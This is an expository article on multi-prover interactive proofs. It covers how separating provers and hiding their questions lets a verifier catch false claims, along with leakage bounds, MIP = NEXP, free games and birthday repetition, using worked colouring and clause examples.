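# Hiding each prover's question from the others in cross-checking protocols

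## Questioning two provers separately

Comparing the answers of two witnesses who cannot hear each other is an old way of catching a lie. In the story of Susanna, which Catholic Bibles print as chapter 13 of the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a married woman of lying with a young man in her husband's garden. They testify together in public, and the assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Daniel has the two men separated and asks each one which tree he saw the couple under. One elder names a mastic tree and the other an oak. USCCB's *Daniel, Chapter 13*, the text of the US Catholic bishops, points out that the mastic is small and the oak is large. An honest mix-up is therefore hard to believe. The assembly spares Susanna and puts the elders to death.

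Daniel needed a question that the elders had not prepared for, and he needed to keep the second elder from hearing the first one's answer. He did not need to know what had happened in the garden. If the two had agreed beforehand to say it was a mastic tree, the same question would not have exposed them.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve and to check, has a precise version of this procedure: the multi-prover interactive proof. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party, which asks questions and then accepts or rejects a claim. A prover is a powerful party that answers the questions and that the verifier does not trust. In the standard theory the verifier is a program that can toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps may grow only like a fixed power of the length of the claim. The provers may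 compute anything at all. (A prover can also be an AI model, as in the work of Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.)

A protocol has completeness if the verifier accepts a true claim from honest provers, always or with high probability. Its soundness error is the highest probability with which cheating provers can get a false claim accepted. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced the model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* and required acceptance with probability above 2/3 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false. The exact fractions matter little, because the verifier can repeat the protocol with fresh questions to make the error arbitrarily small.

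### The two-prover game

When the verifier asks each prover just one question, the protocol becomes a game that the two provers try to win together. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, build the game from these parts:

- a set S of questions for the first prover and a set T of questions for the second;
- a question distribution π, so that the verifier draws the pair (s, t) with probability π(s, t), then sends s to the first prover and t to the second;
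- a set A of possible answers for the first prover and a set B for the second;
- an acceptance rule V, where V(a, b | s, t) is 1 if the verifier accepts answers a and b to questions s and t, and 0 if it rejects them.

A strategy is a pair of functions, one that turns each question s into an answer a(s) and one that turns each question t into an answer b(t). The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance that any strategy reaches:

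value = max over a and b of Σ π(s, t) · V(a(s), b(t) | s, t)

A strategy's chance of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of all the question pairs on which the verifier accepts. If the claim is false, the largest such sum over all strategies is the soundness error.

The provers know π and V in full. Before the questions arrive, they may meet, agree on any strategy and share a long string of random bits. Once the questioning starts, they may not exchange messages, and neither may see the messages between the verifier and the other prover.

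Cleve and colleagues describe a family of games, the smallest of which uses a triangle. Two provers claim that they can colour its corners with two colours so that no side joins two corners of the same colour. The claim is false, because there are three corners and each is joined to both of the others. The verifier numbers the corners 0, 1 and 2 and picks one of six question pairs with equal probability. In three of the pairs, both provers get the same corner (a repeat question), and their colours must match. In the other three, they get different corners, and their colours must differ. Suppose both provers answer red for corner 0, blue for corner 1 and red for corner 2.

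| First prover's corner | Second prover's corner | Colours must | Answers | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match | red, red | accepts |
| 1 | 1 | match | blue, blue | accepts |
| 2 | 2 | match | red, red | accepts |
| 0 | 1 | differ | red, blue | accepts |
| 1 | 2 | differ | blue, red | accepts |
| 2 | 0 | differ | red, red | rejects |

This strategy wins with probability 5/6, which is the game's value because no strategy does better. To pass all three repeat questions, the provers must use identical colourings. To pass the other three pairs as well, that shared colouring would have to be a correct two-colouring of the triangle, and none exists. Every strategy therefore loses on at least one of the six pairs. If the claim were about a square, which does have a two-colouring, honest provers would answer from it and the verifier would always accept.

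The triangle also shows a weakness in Daniel's method. A verifier that always asked both provers the same question would never catch them, because they can agree on one colouring and stick to it. The verifier catches them only because it also asks about neighbouring corners and they cannot tell which kind of question pair they have been given.

The value formula leaves out the random bits that the provers may share, and one might suspect that cheating provers could use them to do better. They cannot. Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, gives the short proof:

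1. Once the shared string has a particular value r, both answers are plain functions of the questions, so the provers win with some probability w(r) that is no higher than the value.
2. Their overall chance of winning is the average of w(r) over all strings r.
3. An average is never higher than its largest term, so some single string does at least as well, and the provers could have agreed on that string from the start.

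Private coin tosses do not help either, since a private coin can be treated as a part of the shared string that only one prover uses. The proof does require the provers to choose their string independently of the verifier's questions. It also does not cover shared quantum entanglement, which provers on ordinary computers do not have. Entanglement lets separated parties produce correlations that no shared list of bits can reproduce, and Cleve and colleagues give a quantum strategy that wins the triangle game with probability of about 0.93.

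### Why a second prover helps

Suppose the verifier put both triangle questions to a single prover, one after the other. The prover would name a colour for the first corner, wait for the second question, and then repeat the colour or switch to the other one, whichever the rule required. Because it would know both questions before giving its second answer, it would pass every time, whereas the same six question pairs limit two separated provers to a 5/6 chance of passing.

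A separated prover has no such freedom, because in a single round its answer depends only on its own question and a shared string, which the proof above shows it might as well fix in advance. Its behaviour is therefore a table with one answer per question, complete before the verifier asks anything. If the claim is false, the tables must contain a flaw somewhere, and the verifier checks randomly chosen entries for it.

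With a triangle, the verifier could ask for all three colours at once and see the problem directly. The fixed table is useful when it is far too long to read. If each question is 100 bits long, the table has 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. No verifier can read them all, but it can ask for any entry, and because the provers are separated, they settled that entry before the verifier chose it.

Many protocols need to read several entries of the table, and a prover that receives several questions can start adapting its answers again. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), address this by having the verifier put all its questions to the first prover, then put one of them, chosen at random, to the second. The verifier rejects if the two answers to that question differ. The second prover sees only one question, so its answers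 form a fixed table. The first prover can still adapt, but it risks detection if it departs from that table. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the table on just one, the verifier detects this with probability at least 1/100.

Repetition makes up for the low chance of catching the provers in any one round. Provers that run a 1-in-100 risk of being caught in each of 1,000 rounds escape every time with probability 0.99^1000, which is less than 1 in 20,000. For the triangle, 26 rounds are enough to push the provers' chance below 1 percent. The provers must not talk to each other during a round, but Babai and colleagues add that they may talk between rounds, because the bound on each round holds whatever happened in the earlier ones.

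### From alibis to MIP = NEXP

Ben-Or and colleagues came to the model from cryptography. They wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. The known constructions for a broad class of problems assumed, without proof, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Using two provers let them replace this assumption with physical separation. They imagined a bank customer with two cards and a machine that checks one card against the other while stopping them from communicating. They also proved that two provers can do anything that a larger number can, but left open whether two can prove more than a single prover can.

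*On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, showed that a verifier with several separated provers can check exactly the same claims as a verifier with access to one enormous table whose entries nobody can change after the questioning begins. It also showed that such a verifier can check only claims in the class NEXP.

NEXP is the set of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. For an input of 100 symbols, such a proof might run to 2^100 symbols or more. MIP is the set of problems for which separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every "yes" and have only a small chance of passing off a "no" as a "yes". Every problem in MIP is also in NEXP, because the provers' full answer tables can serve as a proof that they would convince the verifier.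 A computer can check this proof by working out the verifier's decision for every possible sequence of coin tosses. The tables are exponentially long and the checking takes exponential time, both of which NEXP allows.

Few people expected the model to come near that ceiling. Researchers suspected that separated provers could not even establish that a logical formula has no solution. Four results overturned this view within about two months, and Babai gives their dates in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a multi-prover protocol for the permanent, a function of a matrix that is extremely hard to compute. On 13 December, Nisan and three colleagues circulated a version that needed only one prover. On 26 December, Adi Shamir announced that a single prover can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer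 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund sent out their proof that two provers reach the ceiling, which gives MIP = NEXP.

The theorem means that a polynomial-time verifier can check claims whose written proofs are far too long for it to read, provided it can question two separated provers. The proof recasts the long table as the values of a polynomial, so that random spot checks can expose a flaw. With a single prover, the verifier can check only claims in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class. Babai and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference described above between a prover that can adapt its later answers and a fixed table.

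Researchers still use the multi-prover model. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) use it to convince a verifier that a logical formula has no solution, a task that once looked hopeless. The usual written proofs can be exponentially longer than the formula. In their tests, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a program that reads the whole proof, while the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver.

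### No messages and no inference

The model requires that the provers exchange no messages during the questioning and that neither can infer what the verifier asked the other. People often merge these two conditions into one phrase, "the provers cannot communicate". Ben-Or and colleagues included both when they compared the provers to two suspects with a rehearsed alibi, who sit in separate rooms and cannot anticipate the interrogator's randomised questions.

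If the first condition fails, the second usually fails too, since a prover can just forward its question. But the second can fail even when the first holds. For example, if the verifier always sends corner 0 of the triangle to one prover and corner 1 to the other, the provers can win every time without communicating, by answering red and blue. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2021) mention a more general case in "MIP* = RE". If the provers learn the random seed from which the verifier generates its questions, each can work out both questions, and together they can easily defeat the protocol.

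A verifier cannot confirm the first condition from the answers alone. Czerner and colleagues note that the verifier in their own protocol cannot check that two provers are independent, so anyone who uses such a protocol has to trust the arrangement that keeps them apart. The verifier has much more control over the second condition, because it chooses the questions and keeps its coin tosses private. Babai and colleagues note that the timing of messages could still leak information, so they fix the order and time of every message in advance, whatever the provers answer.

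A prover can also have partial information about its partner's question. In the triangle game, a first prover that receives corner 0 knows that its partner is equally likely to have received corner 0 or corner 1, so it can guess the partner's question correctly half the time. The value of 5/6 accounts for this, because the formula covers every strategy, including those that use what one question reveals about the other. It does not account for anything the provers learn about each other's questions from other sources.

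## When guessing the partner's question lets a prover cheat

Some hints about a partner's question barely weaken a test, while others that look much smaller let the provers get a false claim accepted every time. Distinguishing them requires measuring both how often a prover can name its partner's question and how often the provers can win with what they know.

### Guessing probability and side information

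The guessing probability is the chance that a prover, using all it knows, correctly names its partner's question. Let z stand for everything the prover knows, including its own question. Its best guess is whichever question t is most likely given z, so

guessing probability = Σ over z of Pr(z) · max over t of Pr(t | z)

Thinh, Sheridan and Scarani (2013), in *Min-entropy sources for Bell tests*, apply the same formula to the whole question pair and express the result in bits as min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the guessing probability. If a prover guesses correctly one time in eight, the min-entropy is 3 bits. They point out that questions can look perfectly random to an outsider even when someone with the right information can predict every one. The formula therefore depends on what the prover knows as well as on how varied the questions are.

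The formula gives an average, and *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) treats the worst case separately. After one unusually revealing z, a prover may be certain of its partner's question even though the average is low.

Side information is anything about the questions, beyond the prover's own question, that reaches it before it answers. Suppose that when the questions are s and t, the first prover receives u and the second receives v with probability P(u, v | s, t). Then

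value with side information = max over a and b of Σ π(s, t) · P(u, v | s, t) · V(a(s, u), b(t, v) | s, t)

where the sum runs over all s, t, u and v. This is the ordinary value of a larger game in which the verifier sends (s, u) to the first prover and (t, v) to the second. The earlier results about two-prover games therefore still hold, including the fact that shared random bits do not help.

### A clause and one of its variables

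Three variables, x, y and z, are each either true or false. A clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "x or not-y or z". An assignment of true and false to the variables violates the clause only if all three conditions fail. Placing the "nots" in every possible way gives eight clauses, and every assignment violates exactly one of them. For example, setting all three variables to true violates "not-x or not-y or not-z" and satisfies the other seven. The claim that some assignment satisfies all eight clauses is therefore false.

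The verifier can test this claim with a protocol that *AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) calls the clause/variable game. The verifier picks a clause at random, then picks one of its three variables. The first prover sees the clause and gives values for all three variables. The second prover sees only the chosen variable and gives its value. The verifier accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the chosen variable.

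The second prover has only three possible questions, so its strategy amounts to one fixed assignment, say "all true". Seven times in eight, that assignment satisfies the clause and the first prover can repeat it. One time in eight, the verifier picks the clause that the assignment violates, and the first prover has to change one variable's value to satisfy it. The verifier notices if it asked the second prover about that variable, which happens with probability 1/3. The provers therefore lose with probability 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24. The same reasoning applies to any other assignment, so the value is 23/24. Aaronson and colleagues prove more generally that if every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses, the value is at most 1 − ε/3.

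Without a hint, the first prover names its partner's variable correctly one time in three. Suppose that a hint raises this to some higher probability p and leaves the other two variables equally likely. When the violated clause comes up, the first prover now changes one of the two variables that it does not expect the verifier to ask about. Its risk in such a round falls from 1/3 to (1 − p)/2, so

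rejection per round = 1/8 × (1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)/16

For p = 1/3 this gives 1/24 again, and for p = 0.8 it gives 1/80. To push the provers' chance of passing below 1 percent, a verifier needs 109 independent rounds without the hint and 367 with it, more than three times as many. The test still works with the hint because the prover still guesses wrong one time in five.

### One bit about the kind of question

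The second example is a colouring test like the triangle game. It has four corners, each joined by a line to the other three (the complete graph on four vertices). The provers claim that they can colour the corners with three colours so that no line joins two corners of the same colour. The claim is false, because at least two of the four corners must share a colour, and every two corners are joined.

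In half the rounds, the verifier sends both provers the same randomly chosen corner, and their colours must match. In the other half, it sends them two different corners, and their colours must differ. Each of the four same-corner pairs then has probability 1/8, and each of the twelve ordered pairs of different corners has probability 1/24.

Suppose both provers colour the corners 1, 2, 3 and 3. They pass every repeat question and fail only when the verifier asks about the two corners coloured 3, which it can do in either order, so they lose with probability 2/24 = 1/12. Every other shared colouring also gives at least one pair of corners the same colour, so none does better. If the provers' colourings differ at even one corner, they fail the repeat question for that corner and lose with probability at least 1/8, which is worse than 1/12. The value is therefore 11/12.

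If one prover learns a single bit, whether the round is a repeat, the value rises from 11/12 to 1. That prover answers "colour 2" on repeats and "colour 1" otherwise, its partner always answers "colour 2", and they pass every round. Even a small difference in wording between repeat questions and the rest could reveal that bit.

The informed prover's probability of guessing its partner's corner has risen only from 1/2 to 2/3. It knows the corner on repeats, but in the other rounds it still has three corners to choose from.

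### Predicting and profiting

Raising the probability of guessing the partner's question from 1/3 to 4/5 weakened the clause test only modestly, whereas raising it from 1/2 to 2/3 broke the colouring test. The effects differ because a hint helps the provers only if they can use it to recognise or avoid the few question pairs on which their prepared answers clash. A hint that identifies the partner's question can do this, but a much vaguer one is often enough.

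Other hints in the clause test show the same thing. If the first prover learns the name of one variable that the verifier did not pick, two variables remain, so it can name the right one only half the time. But it can safely change the variable it knows was not picked, so it always wins. If the second prover instead learns only whether the violated clause has come up, the provers can agree in advance to switch x to false when it has. They again always win, although the second prover can name its partner's clause only one time in four.

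| Test | Hint | Informed prover's guessing probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | none (first prover) | 1/3 | 23/24 |
| Clauses | first prover names the variable 80% of the time | 4/5 | 79/80 |
| Clauses | first prover knows the variable in 99% of rounds and has no hint in the rest | 0.993 | 2399/2400 |
| Clauses | first prover can rule out one variable | 1/2 | 1 |
| Clauses | second prover knows whether the violated clause came up | 1/4 | 1 |
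| Colouring | none | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| Colouring | one prover knows whether the round is a repeat | 2/3 | 1 |

A prover that guesses right 99.3 percent of the time can thus be less dangerous than one that guesses right 25 percent of the time. The verifier would need about 11,000 rounds to catch the first prover with 99 percent probability, but it would never catch the second.

For a test to work, then, the provers need not be wholly ignorant of each other's questions. It is enough that they stay uncertain about the right things, and a short argument makes this exact. Suppose that, whatever side information arrives, every question pair remains at least δ times as likely as it was under the question distribution. Whatever strategy the provers then choose, it fails on pairs whose original probabilities add up to at least 1 − value. Those pairs still have at least δ times that probability, so

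rejection per round ≥ δ × (1 − value)

With the 80 percent hint, the probability of each unexpected variable falls from 1/3 to 1/10. That makes δ = 0.3, and 0.3 × 1/24 = 1/80, which matches the earlier figure. A hint that rules out a variable makes δ = 0, and the guarantee disappears.

Physicists have worked on the same problem because they use two-prover games, called Bell tests, to check whether two devices, acting as the provers, share entanglement. A score above the ordinary value is evidence of entanglement only if the devices had no advance knowledge of their questions. The best-known Bell test has four equally likely question pairs, and any fixed set of answers fails on at least one of them. Thinh and colleagues show that ordinary devices can get a perfect score if they can rule out one pair in each round, which raises their chance of naming the pair from 1/4 to 1/3. *Finite Device-Independent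 Extraction of a Block Min-Entropy Source against Quantum Adversaries* (2023) shows that a verifier with a poor source of randomness can still run a valid Bell test by processing its random bits before turning them into questions.

Provers can cheat in larger tests with even less information. The triangle game can also be played on a ring with any odd number of corners. On a ring of 101 corners, the verifier chooses among 202 equally likely pairs, and the best strategies lose on only one of them. The provers can choose which one. Suppose both provers receive a tip naming one pair, picked at random from those the verifier did not choose. They can then use the strategy that loses only on that pair and win every time. The tip raises their chance of guessing the actual pair from 1/202 to just 1/201, so a verifier that monitored only guessing probability would notice almost no change.

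Pütz, Rosset and colleagues (2014), in *Arbitrarily small amount of measurement independence is sufficient to manifest quantum nonlocality*, proved that a suitable Bell test still reveals entanglement as long as the devices can never completely rule out a question pair, however unlikely some pairs become. Šupić, Bancal and Brunner (2022), in *Quantum nonlocality in presence of strong measurement dependence*, found that entanglement can still be detected even when the devices know their questions perfectly in almost all rounds. The 99 percent row in the table is a simple classical example of the same effect.

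Two cases seem to contradict the link between hiding questions and catching lies. In the first, every round is a repeat, so each prover knows its partner's question exactly. The test is worthless, but this knowledge is not the cause. If a triangle test consists only of repeats, provers who share a colouring pass it just as easily when neither knows the other's question. The value is already 1 without any leak, so hiding the questions cannot lower it.

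In the other case, the verifier sends one prover a clause from one formula and the other a variable from an unrelated formula. Neither question reveals anything about the other, so the hiding is perfect, but the verifier cannot check the answers against each other. The first prover can satisfy its clause, the second can give any answer, and the value is again 1. A test is useful only if its acceptance rule compares the two answers and the provers cannot tell when a lie would be detected.

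### What k leaked bits can do

Verifiers rarely know exactly what has leaked, but they may be able to limit how much. If at most k bits of side information reach the provers, the value can grow by a factor of at most 2^k. The proof imagines provers that do without the leak and guess it:

1. Suppose that the provers win with probability w when they receive a k-bit signal.
2. Take the signal away. Before the questions arrive, the provers toss k coins together, and they later answer as though the result were the signal. Whatever the questions are, the coins agree with the missing signal with probability 1/2^k, and in that case the provers answer just as they would have with the real one.
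3. They therefore win without any signal with probability at least w/2^k. Since nobody can beat the value of the game without a signal, w is at most 2^k × value.

The bound is the same whether the bits go to one prover or both, and whether they come from a third party or from a conversation between the provers. For a conversation, the provers guess the whole transcript in advance. Jain and Kundu (2021) state the same bound for provers that share entanglement in *A direct product theorem for quantum communication complexity*.

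The bound is useful when the value is tiny. If cheating provers can win with probability 2^−40, then 10 leaked bits raise this to at most 2^−30, or about one in a billion. One leaked bit gives a limit of 2 × 23/24 for the clause test and 2 × 11/12 for the colouring test. Both limits are above 1, so they rule nothing out, and the examples above show that one well-chosen bit does raise both values to 1. The bound also rules nothing out after a single leaked bit for any other test that cheating provers can pass more than half the time.

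Repeating the test lowers the soundness error, so the test can tolerate some leaks. Over 1,000 independent rounds of the clause test, cheating provers survive with probability (23/24)^1000, or about 2^−61. If 20 bits leak over the whole run, their chance is still below one in a trillion. If one bit leaks in every round, repetition doesn't help, because the right bit lets the provers win every round. The break-even rate for this guarantee is log₂(24/23), or about 0.06 bits per round, slightly more than one bit every 17 rounds.

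Fractions of a bit make sense here because some signals say very little. The factor 2^k counts the possible signals. A sharper version of the bound replaces it with

Σ over u of max over s and t of P(u | s, t)

where u is now the complete signal, including whatever either prover receives. For each signal the provers use one strategy, which wins on question pairs whose original probabilities add up to no more than the value. The signal can scale each of those probabilities by no more than its own term in the sum. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, call the logarithm of this sum the maximal leakage. The tip in the 101-corner game has 202 possible forms, each with a probability of at most 1/201, so the factor is 202/201. That is exactly enough to lift the value from 201/202 to 1. The maximal leakage of this fatal tip is about 0.007 bits.

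Mutual information is a more familiar way to count leaked bits, but it is an average and can be misleading. Consider an example from Issa and colleagues, applied here to a random 128-bit secret. One leak reveals the entire secret one time in eight and otherwise shows only a fixed symbol. Another always reveals the first 17 bits. Their mutual information is about 16.2 and 17 bits, so the first leak looks slightly safer. Yet it lets an eavesdropper name the secret at least one time in eight, whereas the second leaves 111 bits to guess. Maximal leakage correctly ranks the first leak as worse. It also covers cheats who want something other than the secret itself, such as provers who care only about passing the test, because a leak of ℓ bits multiplies the expected gain under any scoring rule by at most 2^ℓ.

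A prover can learn its partner's question through a leak on the verifier's side or by talking to its partner during the round, and the two routes are closely related. In *How much measurement independence is needed in order to demonstrate nonlocality?*, Barrett and Gisin (2010) proved that advance knowledge of the questions can replace any conversation between the provers, and that this knowledge need not contain more bits, measured as mutual information, than the conversation. In *Violations of locality and free choice are equivalent resources in Bell experiments*, Blasiak, Pothos and colleagues (2021) showed that the share of rounds in which provers must communicate to fake a given set of results is exactly the share in which they need known or rigged questions if they cannot communicate.

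In the colouring test, a message can replace the tip about repeats. Neither prover can send that tip, since neither knows whether the round is a repeat. Suppose instead that the first prover colours corners A, B, C and D with 1, 2, 1 and 2, and uses one bit to tell the second prover whether its own corner is in the pair A, B or the pair C, D. The provers win every round if the second prover answers from the same colouring when its corner is in the same pair, and answers "colour 3" when it is not.

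### Proof systems that tolerate leaks

The model behind MIP = NEXP forbids the provers from communicating during a round. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026) let two provers exchange up to ℓ bits after seeing their questions. They show that the verifier can still check everything in NEXP even if ℓ is as large as any chosen polynomial in n, the length of the claim, though their protocol uses longer questions and answers.

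Their main method follows from the 2^k bound. They start with a one-round game in which answers have a fixed length and cheating provers fail with some fixed probability. The verifier then plays N copies of the game at once and accepts only if the provers win them all. The chance of cheating successfully shrinks exponentially in N, which outweighs the factor 2^ℓ if ℓ is a small enough fraction of N. A number of copies proportional to ℓ is therefore enough.

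The table gives their results for provers without entanglement. Honest provers with a true claim always pass. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. O(x) means at most a fixed multiple of x once n is large, and "poly" stands for some polynomial.

| Claims | Leak allowed | Question length in bits | Answer length in bits | Soundness error at most |
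|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXP | ℓ bits, both directions | O(ℓ) × poly(n) | O(ℓ) | 1/2 |
| NP | ℓ bits, both directions | O(ℓ log n) | O(ℓ) | 1/2 |
| NP | fixed ℓ, both directions | log n + O(log log n) | fixed | s × 2^ℓ, for any fixed s above 0 |
| NP | fixed ℓ, one direction | 2 log n + O(log log n) | fixed | 3/4 |
| NP | ℓ log n bits for a fixed ℓ, one direction | O(log n) | log n × poly(log log n) | 1 − 1/poly(log log n) |

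For provers that share entanglement, Asadi and colleagues prove a similar result for the class RE, which includes the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. Their proof uses a theorem of Jain and Kundu, who had already shown that two-prover tests for entanglement can withstand a leak proportional to the number of copies played.

The growth in answer length is hard to avoid. Someone who sees both questions can leak the answer the second prover should give, which takes only as many bits as the answer has. A test that resists every k-bit leak must therefore ask for answers longer than k bits. Question length is also a limit, because once ℓ reaches the length of a question, a prover can forward its whole question, and two provers are then no more useful to the verifier than one.

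The one-direction results in the last two rows rest on a different argument, which also explains why the clause test was so fragile. The verifier sends the first prover a randomly chosen constraint on k variables and asks the second prover about one of them. After seeing its question, the first prover may send ℓ bits to the second, which select one of 2^ℓ prepared answer tables. Suppose the claim is so far from true that no table satisfies more than a fraction 1/2^(ℓ+1) of the constraints. Then all the tables together satisfy at most half of the constraints, so at least half the time the verifier picks one that no table satisfies. To satisfy that constraint, the first prover has to contradict its partner's table on at least one of the k variables. The verifier asks about that variable with probability at least 1/k, so it rejects with probability at least 1/(2k). For k = 2, it therefore accepts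 with probability at most 3/4, the value in the results table.

In the eight-clause test, a single table satisfies seven of the eight clauses, so two tables can cover all eight, and one bit is enough to switch between them. When a claim is only slightly false, the provers have few failures to hide and need little information to hide them.

This argument requires the leaked bits to be fixed before anyone who influences them knows the second prover's question. A verifier can ensure this by collecting the first prover's answer before sending the second question. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the restriction to one direction is unnecessary, but they have not removed it. The 2^k bound has no such restriction, but it is useful only when the soundness error is already small.

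The theorems also assume a known limit on how much leaks. Asadi and colleagues suggest that, with such a limit, real systems may not have to keep provers physically apart. They mention a version in which a single machine answers both questions in turn. The limit would then be the amount of memory the machine can carry from one question to the next, but they note that memory is cheap. The proofs leave their constants unspecified, so a designer cannot use them to calculate how many copies of a particular test would withstand, say, 50 leaked bits. The best trade-off is unknown even when only a fixed number of bits can leak.

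## Related questions reveal each other, and independent questions check less

A prover can learn something about its partner's question from its own question, without any leak. In the clause/variable game on a formula with 10,000 variables, each appearing in the same number of clauses, the first prover has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing its partner's variable before the questions arrive. Once it has seen its clause, the chance is one in three, because the verifier always picks a variable from that clause. If the verifier picked a variable from outside the clause, the provers' answers would have no variable in common for it to compare.

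### What a checkable pair reveals

Mutual information puts a number on this. For questions s and t it is

I = Σ π(s, t) · log₂( π(t | s) / π(t) )

which is the average number of bits that one question gives away about the other. In the example, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1/3 divided by 1/10,000, so I is about 11.7 bits. Naming one of 10,000 variables takes 13.3 bits, so the clause gives most of the name away. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and the second prover likewise learns 11.7 bits about its partner's clause.

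Call a pair of questions checkable if the verifier can compare the answers to them. Let ρ be the probability that a pair would be checkable if the verifier drew the two questions independently, each with its usual frequency. A verifier that sends only checkable pairs cannot avoid giving away

I ≥ log₂(1/ρ)

This holds because I is the average of −log₂ of the ratio π(s)π(t)/π(s, t), and an average of −log₂ is never smaller than −log₂ of the average. The average ratio is the probability that two independently drawn questions form a pair the verifier uses, which is at most ρ. In the example, ρ is 3/10,000, and the bound gives exactly 11.7 bits.

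Small claims often avoid this problem. In the eight-clause test of the previous section, every clause contains all three variables, so ρ is 1 and the first prover learns nothing about its partner's variable from the clause. In the colouring test with four corners, every pair of corners is checkable too. The questions reveal about 0.2 bits about each other, but only because the verifier sends both provers the same corner half the time. If it drew the two corners independently, the questions would reveal nothing about each other, and the test would improve. Every strategy fails on at least two of the 16 equally likely pairs, so the value would drop from 11/12 to 7/8.

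For long claims, the verifier usually has to choose between questions that reveal each other and questions that rarely check anything. A clause mentions three variables however many the formula has, so ρ shrinks as the formula grows.

### Free games

Aaronson and colleagues study free games, in which the verifier draws the two questions independently, so that π(s, t) = π(s) · π(t). The mutual information between the questions is then zero, so a prover's own question doesn't help it guess its partner's. Nobody needs to know both questions until the answers are in, so two people in different cities could each toss coins to choose one prover's question.

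When the verifier asks each prover a single question per round, drawing the questions independently requires many more rounds. Suppose that every assignment to the 10,000 variables violates at least 10 percent of the clauses. With related questions, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/30 per round, and 136 rounds bring the provers' chance of passing below 1 percent. If the verifier draws one clause and one variable independently, the clause contains the variable in only 3 rounds out of 10,000 on average. The guaranteed chance of rejection per round falls to 1 in 100,000, and the verifier needs about 460,000 rounds to reach the same 1 percent bound.

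The loss also shows in terms of complexity classes. AM, short for Arthur-Merlin, is the class of problems for which a verifier can check a "yes" by sending one prover random bits and reading its reply. AM(2) is the version with two separated provers, each of which receives independent random bits. Aaronson and colleagues prove that AM(2) = AM, and that the same holds for any polynomial number of provers. Two provers can establish everything in NEXP when their questions are related, but no more than a single prover can when the questions are independent, apart from polynomial savings in resources. AM contains NP, and most theorists expect the two to be equal.

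The proof replaces the two provers with one that sees everything. The verifier picks polynomially many questions at random from each prover's set, sends them all to the single prover and checks every pair of answers. In a free game, the verifier might have sent any of those pairs, so 300 questions on each side give 90,000 checks. Earlier theorems about sampling show that the value of such a small random piece is close to the value of the whole game. If the questions were related and only a sparse set of pairs could be checked, a random sample would contain hardly any of those pairs, and the single prover could answer without contradicting itself. So although each prover in a free game knows nothing about the other's question, the verifier could do almost as well with a single prover that sees all the questions.

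The same property makes the value of a free game comparatively easy to compute. For general two-prover games, approximating the value to within a small constant is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For a free game of size N (the number of question pairs times the number of answer pairs), Aaronson and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the value to within ε in time N^O(log N / ε²). Theorists call this running time quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of N.

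The algorithm picks a random sample of the first prover's questions and tries every possible way of answering them. For each way, it works out the second prover's best replies, as if the first prover could receive only the sampled questions. It then finds the first prover's best answers to those replies over the full set of questions and computes how often this pair of strategies wins. The best pair it finds comes close to the true value. If the second prover has 10,000 possible questions with two possible answers each, a sample of 1,170 questions is enough for an error of 0.1, however many questions the first prover might receive. (Trying every way of answering 1,170 questions is hopeless in practice. The theorem is about how the cost grows.)

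A random sample of the first prover's questions can replace the whole set only because the second prover's question gives no information about the first prover's. In the clause/variable game, the second prover's variable must appear in the first prover's clause. Only a few clauses contain that variable, and a random sample would usually miss them all.

### Batches that overlap by chance

Aaronson and colleagues found a way to compare answers to independent questions. They make the questions so large that two random ones usually have something in common. They call this birthday repetition because two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday.

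Suppose two provers claim to share a table of 10,000 entries, and the verifier asks each of them for 100 entries chosen independently at random. Each entry in the first prover's batch has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the second's, so the expected overlap is 100 × 100/10,000 = 1 entry. The chance of no overlap is roughly 0.99^100, or 37 percent, so the verifier has about a 63 percent chance of being able to compare at least one pair of answers. Neither prover can tell which entries overlap, because every entry in the table, whether or not that prover was asked for it, is equally likely to be in the other's batch.

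The expected overlap depends on the product of the two batch sizes. Doubling both batches raises it to 4 entries, with a 98 percent chance of at least one. Batches of 10 overlap in only about 1 round in 100, so the verifier would need 100 rounds, and ten times as many questions in total as with the original batches, to expect one overlap.

The protocol for 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause of a formula with three conditions per clause, works as follows:

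1. The verifier rewrites the formula using a theorem of Irit Dinur. If no assignment satisfies the original, every assignment to the new formula violates at least a fixed fraction of its clauses. The new formula is only slightly longer. Without this step, a false claim might come down to one bad clause, which a random batch would nearly always miss.
2. It draws k clauses at random and asks the first prover for the values of all their variables.
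3. Independently, it draws l variables at random and asks the second prover for their values.
4. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy all k clauses and the provers agree on every variable that both have valued. If there is no such variable, it has nothing to compare and accepts as long as the clauses are satisfied.

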